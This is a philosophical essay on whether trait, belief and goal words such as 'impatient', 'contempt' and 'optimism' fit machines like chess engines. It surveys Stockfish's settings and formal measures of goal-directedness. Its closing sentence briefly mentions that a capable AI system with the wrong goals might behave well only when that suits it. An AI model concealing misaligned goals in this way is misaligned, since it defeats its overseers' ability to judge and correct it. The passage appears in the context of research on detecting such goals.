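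In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that a belief is a stored representation that obeys particular psychological laws. They cite a card-sorting experiment in which people told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, so a mere disposition to sort them correctly does not explain the difference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute it to the form of the representation, since the second instruction contains negations that people have to process.

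Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also draw on Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's 1959 experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. After a dull task of turning knobs, participants agreed to tell other people that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Unlike $20, $1 was not a good reason to lie, so the poorly paid participants could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a theory of belief has to explain effects like these. A chess program that revises its estimate of a position presumably has no self-image to protect, so it would not have beliefs in their sense.

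However, they treat personality traits differently, saying in a footnote that explaining behaviour by a trait seems "superficial". Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us predict that he will not leave dirty dishes in the sink, but his conscientiousness is not an object in his head that interacts with his other mental states. They allow that a fuller theory might identify mechanisms behind traits. But if even these realists about belief treat ordinary trait explanations as superficial, realism about belief does not by itself show that a chess program cannot have traits. It would show this only if traits were dispositions to form beliefs and other mental states, which is how Westra thinks people usually understand them. Realism about belief would not affect Mary's self-centredness on Andrews's account.

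Ryle rejects the idea that mental words refer to hidden causes. In "Descartes' Myth", the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, he argues that if they did, nobody could tell whether another person was sane, or even distinguish a man from a robot. People could tell intelligent behaviour from stupid behaviour before anyone had a theory of its causes, so they cannot have been relying on such a theory. This explains how people apply the words, but it does not prove that the mechanism behind the behaviour is irrelevant. People could also recognise cats before they knew about DNA, and many would still deny that a convincing robot cat is a cat.

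The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks mechanism is irrelevant to traits. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he argues that anything disposed to act, think and feel exactly as an extravert does would be just as extraverted, even if its brain were radically different or it had no brain. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more molybdenum and feel pleasure when they succeed. People would naturally say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold without first asking what is inside them.

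The mechanism requirement can count Tom as impatient at the board and still exclude the program, because he has ordinary human machinery for impatience, even if only chess sets it off. It works less well for animals, because we would have to study a fish's nervous system before calling the fish aggressive. Fodor's 1987 paper *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* does draw a line among simple organisms. Fodor thought an organism needs representations if it responds to properties that figure in no law of nature. Being a pinned knight is such a property, while brightness is not. A chess program responds to pinned knights, so it arguably does better on this test than a paramecium, and a mechanism requirement need not put every animal above every machine.

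### Feeling

Schwitzgebel deliberately gave feelings to the aliens who value molybdenum. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he says that having a trait means matching its *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions people associate with it. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person, for example, includes responding angrily to small provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and quickly feeling frustrated when thwarted. Some of these dispositions concern behaviour, some concern conscious experience, and others are *cognitive*, such as a tendency to draw certain conclusions.

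The stereotype of an impatient person presumably includes interrupting, feeling irritated at delays and concluding too soon that waiting is pointless. A chess program that takes early gains shows some of this behaviour, but no one has reason to think it has any of the experience.

Ryle thinks feelings are less important to traits than this. He says the vain man never feels vain. If there were a special pang of vanity, the vain man would be the first to notice that he was vain, but he is usually the last. Ryle does expect him to have a sinking feeling when an eminent person forgets his name, but considers boasting a more direct sign of vanity.

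This argument works well for vanity and for Mary's self-centredness, but less well for impatience, since people often feel impatient and can say so. Stout, in *Ryle's conceptions of emotional behaviour*, objects that Ryle discusses brief pangs and lasting traits but neglects cases such as feeling angry with a friend for betraying a confidence. Ana's annoyance with her slow opponent is similar, since it is neither a brief pang nor a lasting trait. The feeling requirement is therefore stronger for some trait words than for others, as a person could dominate every meeting without feeling especially dominant.

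It is less clear that impatience *always* requires irritation. People would disagree about whether someone who pushed to the front of every queue while feeling serene was impatient. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is because the person matches the behavioural part of the stereotype but not the rest. He says that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, and he treats traits as similar. He also allows *in-between* cases. Alfred, for example, owes his career partly to an older colleague. He tells his spouse that he is grateful, and sometimes he feels it, but at other times he resents the debt. Asked whether Alfred is grateful, Schwitzgebel answers "kind of", because once we have described when Alfred feels and acts gratefully and when he does not, there is no further fact to discover.

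Schwitzgebel applies this to machines, though he writes about belief, not impatience. He thinks something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer, however much it behaved like a full one. For such systems he proposes the word *belief\**, which requires the right behaviour but no experience, though he expects people will soon drop the asterisk when they speak. A nursing robot that goes straight to the drawer where it left the pills, and looks there even after someone has moved them, could have a belief\* about where they are.

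We could likewise call a chess program *impatient\**. But the nursing robot Schwitzgebel imagines does most of what a person with the belief would do, while the chess program does only a few of the things an impatient person does. It does not interrupt, fidget or complain. Schwitzgebel excuses some gaps of this kind. A paralysed person can believe there is beer in the fridge without going to get it, because she would go if she could. This excuse does not apply to the program, since nothing suggests that it would complain if it had a voice.

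The way people describe animals provides a better defence of calling the program "impatient". Schwitzgebel notes that when we say what a dog believes, we ignore the part of the stereotype that involves talking, and this misleads nobody because everyone knows dogs cannot talk. We also have stereotypes made for animals, such as "territorial". Chess players could adopt a stereotype made for engines, in which "impatient" covers early captures and hasty attacks and implies nothing about irritation. The word would then be clear and often true, but it would mislead anyone who did not know the special use.

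Tom clearly meets the feeling requirement, because he is irritated at the board. Animals are again harder to classify. If aggression required anger, we could not call a wasp aggressive until we knew whether wasps feel anything. In practice people call wasps aggressive without knowing this, which suggests that they either assume wasps have feelings or ignore that part of the stereotype.

### Degrees along several dimensions

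Shevlin treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, rather than setting a single threshold for it. He starts from people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced a close relative. They may hold this firmly, but they do not work out its consequences, such as where the real relative has gone. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such delusions are partly like beliefs and partly like imaginings. Mental states could then differ in how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states and how much emotion they involve. On this view, a language model's states can be belief-like in some ways without being the same as a person's, and a chess computer's states can be more primitive than either.

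Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum resist in-between cases of belief. They suggest that a person who sincerely says that all races are equal but acts otherwise stores two conflicting beliefs in separate places. This explanation is less of a problem for partial traits than for partial beliefs, since on their own account ordinary trait explanations do not refer to stored items.

For impatience, the dimensions might be how many activities the tendency affects, how similar its causes are to those in people, and whether irritation comes with it. Tom would score low on the first and high on the other two. A chess program might score low on all three and still have a very strong preference for early gains.

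This makes "slightly impatient" ambiguous. It could describe a man who has all the usual signs of impatience in a mild form, or a program that has one sign in an extreme form. An opponent who heard that the program was slightly impatient might expect it to take the bait only occasionally, when in fact it does so almost every time. A better description would be that the program strongly prefers early gains, but only in chess and with no sign of irritation.

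People who accept that description may still disagree about whether the program is impatient. Someone who thinks irritation is essential to impatience will say that a program without it is not impatient, however strongly it prefers early gains. Schwitzgebel's account is less strict, since it allows a partial match to count as an in-between case, but it still does not count a system without feelings as fully impatient.

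## The view that technical terms should replace trait words

One way to settle the dispute over the impatient chess program is to stop calling it impatient. Once everyone agrees that it prefers early gains, the word "impatient" adds either nothing or a claim for which there is no evidence. People who take this view can accept that machines could have traits. They think plainer words would convey the same facts and mislead fewer people.

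### Wishful names

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked his fellow AI researchers' habit of giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A computer runs a procedure the same way whatever it is called, so the name affects only the people who read it. In a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott says that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He proposed calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

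He applied the same test to programs that stored facts as a network of labelled points. In one such network, a link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND is supposed to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* points out that the HAPPINESS point contains nothing except its name. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the stored fact becomes "happiness is a G1073", and the program no longer seems to know much about happiness, because the knowledge came from the reader.

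In a passage that also appears in *Danger of suggestive terminology*, McDermott grants that in ordinary programming it is "liberating and enlightening" to refer to parts of a program by their purposes. Calling a procedure SORT, for instance, does no harm because anyone can check whether it puts a list in order, whereas nobody has an equally simple check for UNDERSTAND.

Chess players who call an engine impatient are in a better position than the programmers McDermott had in mind, because they usually start from the engine's games and have never seen the names in its code. But his test is still useful to them. Suppose they replace "impatient" with "G0034" and list what the engine does. The list might include how often it takes a pawn offered as bait, but it would not include irritation, so anyone who thought the engine was irritated must have got that idea from the word "impatient".

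### Which psychological terms need care

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, are more selective. They see little risk in "memory" and "reinforcement", which have separate histories in computing and psychology, so people seldom confuse the two senses. "Learning" and "behaviour" are used in both fields, but they are broad enough to suit machines as well as animals. Shevlin and Halina worry more about what they call *rich* psychological terms, which have a long and complicated history in the study of minds, such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind". They do not discuss "impatient" or "aggressive", but both words seem closer to "agency" than to "memory", since psychologists have argued for decades about how to define and measure them.

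They are partly concerned that careless use of rich terms confuses science. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to others. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it, and researchers soon found that an animal might pass their tests without it by following a rule about behaviour, such as "an agent will go to the container where it saw the food placed". Psychologists spent the next forty years designing tests to separate the two explanations. An AI researcher ignores this work if they announce that a program has a theory of mind because it passes one of the older tests.

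Shevlin and Halina illustrate a better approach with a 2018 study in which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. The network passed several traditional tests of theory of mind, including one involving false beliefs, although psychologists would say it was only reading behaviour. Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result more interesting. Psychologists had suspected that reading behaviour alone was enough to pass these tests, but they could not show it in animals because they never know everything an animal has learned. Researchers who simply concluded that the network understood minds would have missed this.

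Shevlin and Halina argue that engineers may still need tests from animal research, despite being able to look inside their machines. They say that neural networks are often opaque even to the people who build them, and that scientists still disagree about what processes underlie theory of mind or perception in human adults. Knowing exactly how a machine produces an answer therefore does not settle whether the process deserves the same name as the human one.

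### Words that describe and judge

Shevlin and Halina also worry that rich terms invite premature moral and legal conclusions, because some, and perhaps all, of these terms are *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. Calling a woman "generous" describes her as ready to give and also praises her, while calling her "good", a thin concept, praises her without saying much about what she is like. "Impatient" is usually a mild criticism, and "contemptuous" a harsher one.

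Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. R. M. Hare, whom Shevlin and Halina cite, thought they could. If he was right, an engineer could use "impatient" to mean a preference for early gains, without implying criticism. But listeners would also have to understand the word that way, and most will not have read the engineer's definition. Shevlin and Halina give the example of papers about "intrinsically motivated agents", which might lead readers to think the systems literally have desires, or even some moral responsibility.

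Trait words can also shift blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* observes that responsibility seems less clear when people say a system "decided" than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed it. Suppose a self-driving car pulls out too early and hits a cyclist. "The car was impatient" makes the accident sound like the car's fault, while "the company set the car to accept three-second gaps" describes the same behaviour and makes it clear whom to question.

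Trait words that express praise cause similar trouble. The European Commission's expert group on AI built its ethics guidelines around the phrase "trustworthy AI". The philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. A car that will not start lets its driver down but does not betray her, because it owed her nothing. "Reliable" would cover most of what an official can check about an AI system without implying that the system has good intentions.

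This argument has less force for chess engines, because people don't hold them legally responsible or ask them for financial advice. If a club player thinks an engine despises him, the harm is small.

### Concepts that familiar words may hide

Shevlin and Halina's last reason, which they call the most speculative, is that familiar words may hide what is new about machines. In 2019 machine vision was faster than human vision and more accurate at some kinds of classification, but tiny changes to a picture could make a system mistake one object for something completely different. They suggest that a new concept might describe this combination of strengths and weaknesses better than "perception" does. Psychologists have coined terms for new concepts before, including "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", and people now use both in ordinary conversation.

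Chess programmers already have one such term, the *horizon effect*. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may throw away a pawn to delay the loss of a rook, because the delay pushes the loss just beyond the end of its search. A spectator might call the program stubborn or desperate, but neither word would help him predict that the problem will go away if the program searches two moves deeper.

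*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) gives some support to this worry. Using hundreds of thousands of research articles, it shows that human-like terms are becoming more common in work on language models, and it identifies five assumptions that go with them, including that a model must reason in natural language. Each assumption has alternatives that few researchers have explored. But the paper also acknowledges that the assumptions are often useful, so the evidence supports trying other vocabularies alongside human-like terms more than it supports banning those terms.

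### Ambiguity that benefits the speaker

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, make a more political case for plain words. A word is *polysemous* if it has two or more related meanings, which is normal and usually harmless. Polysemy becomes *strategic* when speakers benefit from leaving more than one meaning open. LaCroix and colleagues call one form of this *glosslighting*, a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". For example, a company might advertise an "agent" that plans and makes decisions, then reply to a critic that an agent is only a program that calls a language model in a loop. LaCroix and colleagues think this counts as glosslighting even if the company does not intend to mislead anyone, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable, and they do not accept scare quotes or a disclaimer in a footnote as an excuse.

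They compare two articles from *The New York Times*. In 1958 the newspaper reported that the US Navy expected a new computer to be conscious of its existence. In 2018 it published an article describing the chess program AlphaZero as having a "romantic, attacking style". The comparison is a little unfair to the second article, because anyone can count the sacrifices and attacks in AlphaZero's games, whereas nobody knew how to check a computer for consciousness. The comparison is more apt for the 2018 article's claim that AlphaZero seemed to express insight.

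LaCroix and colleagues list literal substitutes to use with journalists and policymakers, though they accept that specialists may need their shorthand. For "personality" they suggest "fine-tuned output style or roleplay". This might suit a chatbot, but it would not describe a chess engine that learned its style by playing against itself.

Some of the other substitutes are inaccurate or bring back the words they were supposed to replace. "Hallucination" becomes "output divergence from training distribution", but the same paper explains elsewhere that a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence *given* its training distribution. These cannot both be right as general accounts, and a reader who learned only the literal term would be misinformed. The substitute for "scheming" begins with "goal-conditioned text", although GOAL was one of the names McDermott complained about.

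They also acknowledge that some metaphors have helped science. Psychologists' work on reinforcement in animals influenced reinforcement learning algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. Researchers in both fields used the words "reward" and "learning" without assuming that brains and programs were the same. They think this was safer when mostly experts used the words, and became riskier once the public began to use and talk about AI. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* goes further and asks people to rephrase deliberately in everyday speech too, while admitting that this may feel awkward at first.

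### Contempt in Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine stronger than any human player. From 2012 to 2021 it had a setting called *contempt*. This setting is a good test of the replacement view because anyone can find out exactly what it did.

Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and normally score a draw as zero. An engine that is slightly behind will therefore take a draw if it can, even against a weak opponent it would probably beat by playing on. The usual remedy, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor*, is to adjust the score of a draw for the difference in strength between the program and its opponent. Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, added what he called a "very crude" version to Stockfish. It subtracted the contempt setting from the score of a draw by repetition or by the fifty-move rule. A negative setting made the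 engine seek draws, and the default of zero changed nothing.

Suppose Stockfish can either repeat moves and draw, or play on in a position that it scores at −10 centipawns. If contempt is 0, the draw scores 0, so the engine takes it. If contempt is 20, the draw scores −20, so the engine plays on. An engine that is 30 centipawns behind takes the draw at either setting. A contempt of 20 changes the engine's choice only when it is less than 20 centipawns (a fifth of a pawn) behind.

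The developers later changed how the setting worked. Nicolet (2017) wanted the engine to stay in a complicated middlegame when it was slightly worse, instead of simplifying into a drawn endgame (*Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*). Birchfield, syzygy and colleagues (2021) discuss the new method in the chess forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt*. A draw by repetition scored 0 again, and the engine added a bonus to its own side's score. This bonus was twice as large in the middlegame as in the endgame, since a stronger player has more chances to win while many pieces remain on the board.

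Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, then set the default to 20 centipawns. This was the highest value that passed a test against the existing version, as 25 failed. If we simplify by taking the bonus to be 20 in a full middlegame and 10 in a bare endgame, the same engine, 10 centipawns behind, compares these scores:

| Version and setting | Score of the draw | Score of playing on | Choice |
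|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, contempt 0 | 0 | −10 | Draw |
| 2012, contempt 20 | −20 | −10 | Play on |
| 2018, contempt 20, middlegame | 0 | +10 | Play on |
| 2018, contempt 20, endgame | 0 | 0 | No preference |

The setting worked well against weaker opponents. Over 20,000 games against an old version of Stockfish, the engine finished 121 Elo points ahead without the new contempt setting and 154 points ahead with contempt set to 40. This raised its share of the available points from about 67% to about 71%. The engine would have scored the same if the setting had been called G0034, so contempt passes McDermott's test as long as nobody claims that it involves scorn.

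Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, made part of the setting dynamic. The engine started from a fixed 18 centipawns and added up to 20 when winning or subtracted up to 20 when losing, for a total between −2 and 38. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, removed the fixed part, which users could set, and renamed the dynamic part `trend`, "to better describe what it does".

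Stockfish's developers removed the contempt option because they could not get it to work with the neural network the engine had started using to evaluate positions, not because its name had misled anyone.

### What "contempt" gets wrong

Stockfish's contempt is a number that a person chose or left at the default, but a player who reads that the engine has contempt for its opponents might think it has judged them weak. With the same number, the engine would use the same rule against a beginner and a world champion. A person who has contempt for an opponent also tends to get careless, whereas the developers ran thousands of test games to choose a default that did not weaken the engine.

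The word "contempt" fits even less well when someone uses the engine to analyse a game. *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (syzygy1, 2018) added a menu that let users apply contempt for White, Black, both or neither. With "both", the engine favoured each side in turn. A person would not scorn White on one move and Black on the next, but an engine can easily add a number to each side's score in turn. The same note describes the "so-called" contempt as an optimism value, so at least one developer could see that the word did not quite fit.

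For the 2012 version, "draw penalty" would have been just as short and more accurate. It would lose only the hint that the setting is meant for use against weaker opponents, which a manual could explain in one sentence.

"Contempt" is harder to replace with a technical term in the 2018 version. "Draw penalty" would be false, because a repetition again scored zero. "A bonus to the engine's own score that shrinks as pieces leave the board" is accurate, but a chess player would have to work out how it affects the engine's play. A player who read "contempt" would expect the engine to avoid draws, turn down exchanges and keep playing in slightly worse positions. The word also stayed useful when the mechanism changed, much as McCarthy's three beliefs describe thermostats that work in different ways.

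A technical name is not always clearer than a trait word. "Trend" suggests a change over time, such as a score that has been rising for several moves, but the dynamic part of Cardanobile's formula depended on the engine's current score. Someone who knew only the name `trend` could easily guess wrong about what it did and would not know how it affected the engine's play.

### Why the experts kept using trait words

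Five months after the contempt setting disappeared, Nicolet (2021) introduced a setting called "optimism" in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, describing it as similar in spirit to contempt. It makes the engine take slightly more risks by keeping the tension when defending and keeping even more pieces on the board when ahead. The variable is still called `optimism` in a 2026 copy of the Stockfish source code.

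"Optimism" is a better name than "contempt" because it implies nothing about the opponent. It also suggests a side effect that *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship* later found. Positions that Stockfish scored at +200 centipawns had an expected result of 0.80, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Positions scored at −200 had an expected result of 0.13, but a symmetrical scale would give 0.20. Compared with good positions, bad ones were worse than their scores implied, and the analysis traces this to the optimism setting. A user who took the name seriously might have thought to look for an error in that direction.

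The developers use such words freely in their technical notes. Nicolet writes about what the engine "feels" and "thinks", and Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180304-1555*, warns that a new version will enter "panic mode" sooner when it is behind, meaning that it will try harder to draw. McCarthy's test of usefulness explains this choice of words, because a short label lets one developer tell another how the engine will play without going through the formula. The developers can read every line of the code, so they do not use these words out of ignorance.

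This does not fully answer LaCroix and colleagues, who worry mainly about readers who cannot check the code. A developer who reads "panic mode" knows it refers to a few numbers in a search, but a newspaper reader may not. That is a reason to define the label when the audience changes, as Cardanobile did in the same sentence, but only sometimes a reason to drop it. When a word implies blame or has legal significance, as "impatient" might after a car accident, the plain description is safer, even if longer.

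Experts can also use trait words too loosely among themselves. xoto10 (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20220515-1820*, adjusted the optimism setting to make Stockfish "play more aggressively". In the longer of two tests, the new version won 17,512 games, lost 17,178 and drew 30,886, and the developers adopted it. Those results are evidence that the engine became slightly stronger, but testing whether it became more aggressive would have required defining aggression in chess and measuring it.

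## Whether goals explain what a narrow system does

People who call an engine aggressive usually assume it is trying to win. Dennett's intentional stance allows attributing such a goal when doing so predicts behaviour well, but Dennett gave no formula for how good the predictions must be. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have proposed formulas. Their tests sometimes give conflicting results for the same machine, largely because of choices the tester makes beforehand.

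### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever serves it best. Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

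P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose we watch a simple chess program in five positions. In each, it has two plausible moves, one of which captures a piece. The capture is the better move in three positions and the worse move in two. The device description is "it captures whenever it can", and the agent description is "it tries to win". To allow for mistakes, each description gives its predicted move a probability of 0.9 and the other move 0.1.

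The program plays the better move all five times. The agent description gives this a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The device description gives it 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.007, because it predicted two of the moves wrongly. The probability that the program is an agent is therefore 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.007), or about 0.99. All the evidence comes from the two positions where the descriptions disagree. If the program had captured in one of them, the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

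A sceptic could propose a better rule, such as "capture unless the piece is defended", which might fit all five moves. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues handle this by giving longer rules a lower starting probability. Each extra bit in a rule's description halves that probability, so a rule ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable.

They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, which still allowed about a hundred trillion rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times more probable than the device description did. The agent description also fitted much better when the triangle took 66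 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Running in circles and following walls were both classified as device behaviour, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls". Random wandering fitted both descriptions badly and was rated 92% likely to come from a device.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away towards a different one. The device description fitted this path better if agents had to keep a single goal. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description fitted overwhelmingly better. The path was the same in both cases, so the result depended on their assumptions about what an agent could be like. They accept this and call the probability subjective.

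Orseau and colleagues discuss real narrow systems only informally. They place a thermostat "on the knife edge", because "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose a move without looking ahead, is a much better candidate for having a goal. "It wants to win at Go" is short, whereas the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The same reasoning should apply to a chess engine. But "it wants to win" helps predict moves only if the observer can work out which moves are good. A computer could calculate the best route exactly on the small grid, while in chess the observer would need another strong engine. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only on small grids.

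### Goals that fit anything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to achieve some goal in some imagined environment. They imagine an environment in which the system fails forever if it ever departs from its actual behaviour. A chess program that always resigns on its first move then counts as a perfect agent that believes resigning is its only way to succeed, much as Dennett's lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is.

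McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever explain much, but their framework does not yet rank attributions. Their theorem means that the Bayesian comparison depends heavily on how the tester weights the goals. It does not refute the comparison, because the tester can give contrived goals little weight or leave them out.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem by having the tester choose in advance which outcomes the system might care about. They measure how much better we can predict the system if we suppose it pursues such an outcome than if we guess at random. For every level of success the system could have, from the worst possible to perfect, they construct a policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They take the score of the policy that best predicts the system and subtract the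 score for random guessing.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

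Reaching a hard goal is stronger evidence that a system is pursuing it than reaching an easy one. In a larger grid with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was a strip of four, because more policies do well when the target is larger. Similarly, beating a grandmaster is better evidence that an engine is trying to win than beating a beginner who gives away the queen.

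The choice of outcome still matters, because any deterministic program can get the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own moves. A tester should therefore choose something like the result of the game. The score also covers only the situations the system meets. An engine that had learned to keep its pieces rather than to win might look as if it aimed at winning in most games, but the two goals would lead to different moves when winning required a sacrifice.

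A low score might also reflect a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. By this standard, a weak chess program could be fully goal-directed even if it lost nearly every game.

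### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way, provided it had a chance to learn about the change. The paper argues for this definition with the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly. A test that considers only what a system does might mistake the rock for an agent. Under the paper's definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

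Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse, this time on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left.

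In the full procedure, the experimenter changes one part of the setup at a time, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. This can also separate goals from means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to getting cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Suppose an electrician reverses a heater's wiring, so that it cools the room when the thermostat calls for heat. On a cold day, the room gets colder and the thermostat keeps calling for heat. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the reversed wiring. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* is therefore an agent.

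By contrast, the measure from MacDermott and colleagues could score the reversed thermostat as high as a working one. The reversed thermostat reliably drives the room away from the set temperature, and reliably missing a target is as unlikely to be an accident as reliably hitting it. They mention a possible correction, making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

Kenton and colleagues say that most policies learned by reinforcement learning are not agents once training ends, although the training process is one. They do not discuss chess, but their claim applies to a chess program that chooses moves without looking ahead. If the rules changed so that every capture also removed the capturing piece, a human player would soon stop using the queen to take pawns. A program with a frozen policy would keep losing its queen this way, so it fails the test. If the same program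 were still training under the new rules, it would lose games because of those captures and training would make them rarer, so the program and its training process together pass.

An engine that searches ahead is harder to classify, because it uses its own copy of the rules to work out what could happen next. If a programmer updates that copy, the search will show that taking the pawn loses the queen, and the engine can avoid the capture without retraining. If nobody updates it, the engine will make the same mistake as the frozen policy. Whether the engine passes depends on whether we regard the update as giving the engine information about the world or as rebuilding it.

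| Change | What we count as the system | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Heater now cools | Thermostat alone | No |
| Heater now cools | Thermostat and its designers | Yes |
| Captures remove both pieces | Frozen chess policy alone | No |
| Captures remove both pieces | Chess policy and its training process | Yes |
| Captures remove both pieces | Search engine, with the rules as information it receives | Yes |
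| Captures remove both pieces | Search engine, with the old rules built in | No |

The answer also depends on which variables the tester includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the variables are a designer's blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three included, their procedure identifies the blueprint as a decision and a correct reading as its goal. The thermometer itself becomes the decision if the tester leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the tester leaves out the reading. Kenton and colleagues consider each of these results reasonable in its context.

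### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem affects every test of agency. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system does not determine, and they call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

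A frozen chess policy seems to adapt, because it plays different moves in different positions, but it also seems to follow a fixed rule, because it gives the same move, or the same probabilities over moves, whenever a position recurs. Both descriptions are correct, so a tester has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Goals raise a similar problem, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°.

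Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They call the choices arbitrary, but someone with a particular question often has a good reason to prefer one frame. A player who wants to know how today's engine will handle new rules should consider the frozen engine alone, while a developer who wants to know how next month's version will play should include the training. Once the frame is fixed, the answer can be objective, just as a passenger walking down a train has a definite speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground.

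Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify a system's single goal. It matters less for a chess engine because the rules define winning precisely, although "win" and "win quickly" are still different goals.

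Looking inside the system might settle the matter. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because it defines agency as that behaviour. Dennett would not consider this a fault, since he thinks that having beliefs and desires is just being predictable in the right way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests behaviour and also examines internal representations, partly because a capable system with the wrong goals might still behave well when that is useful to it.

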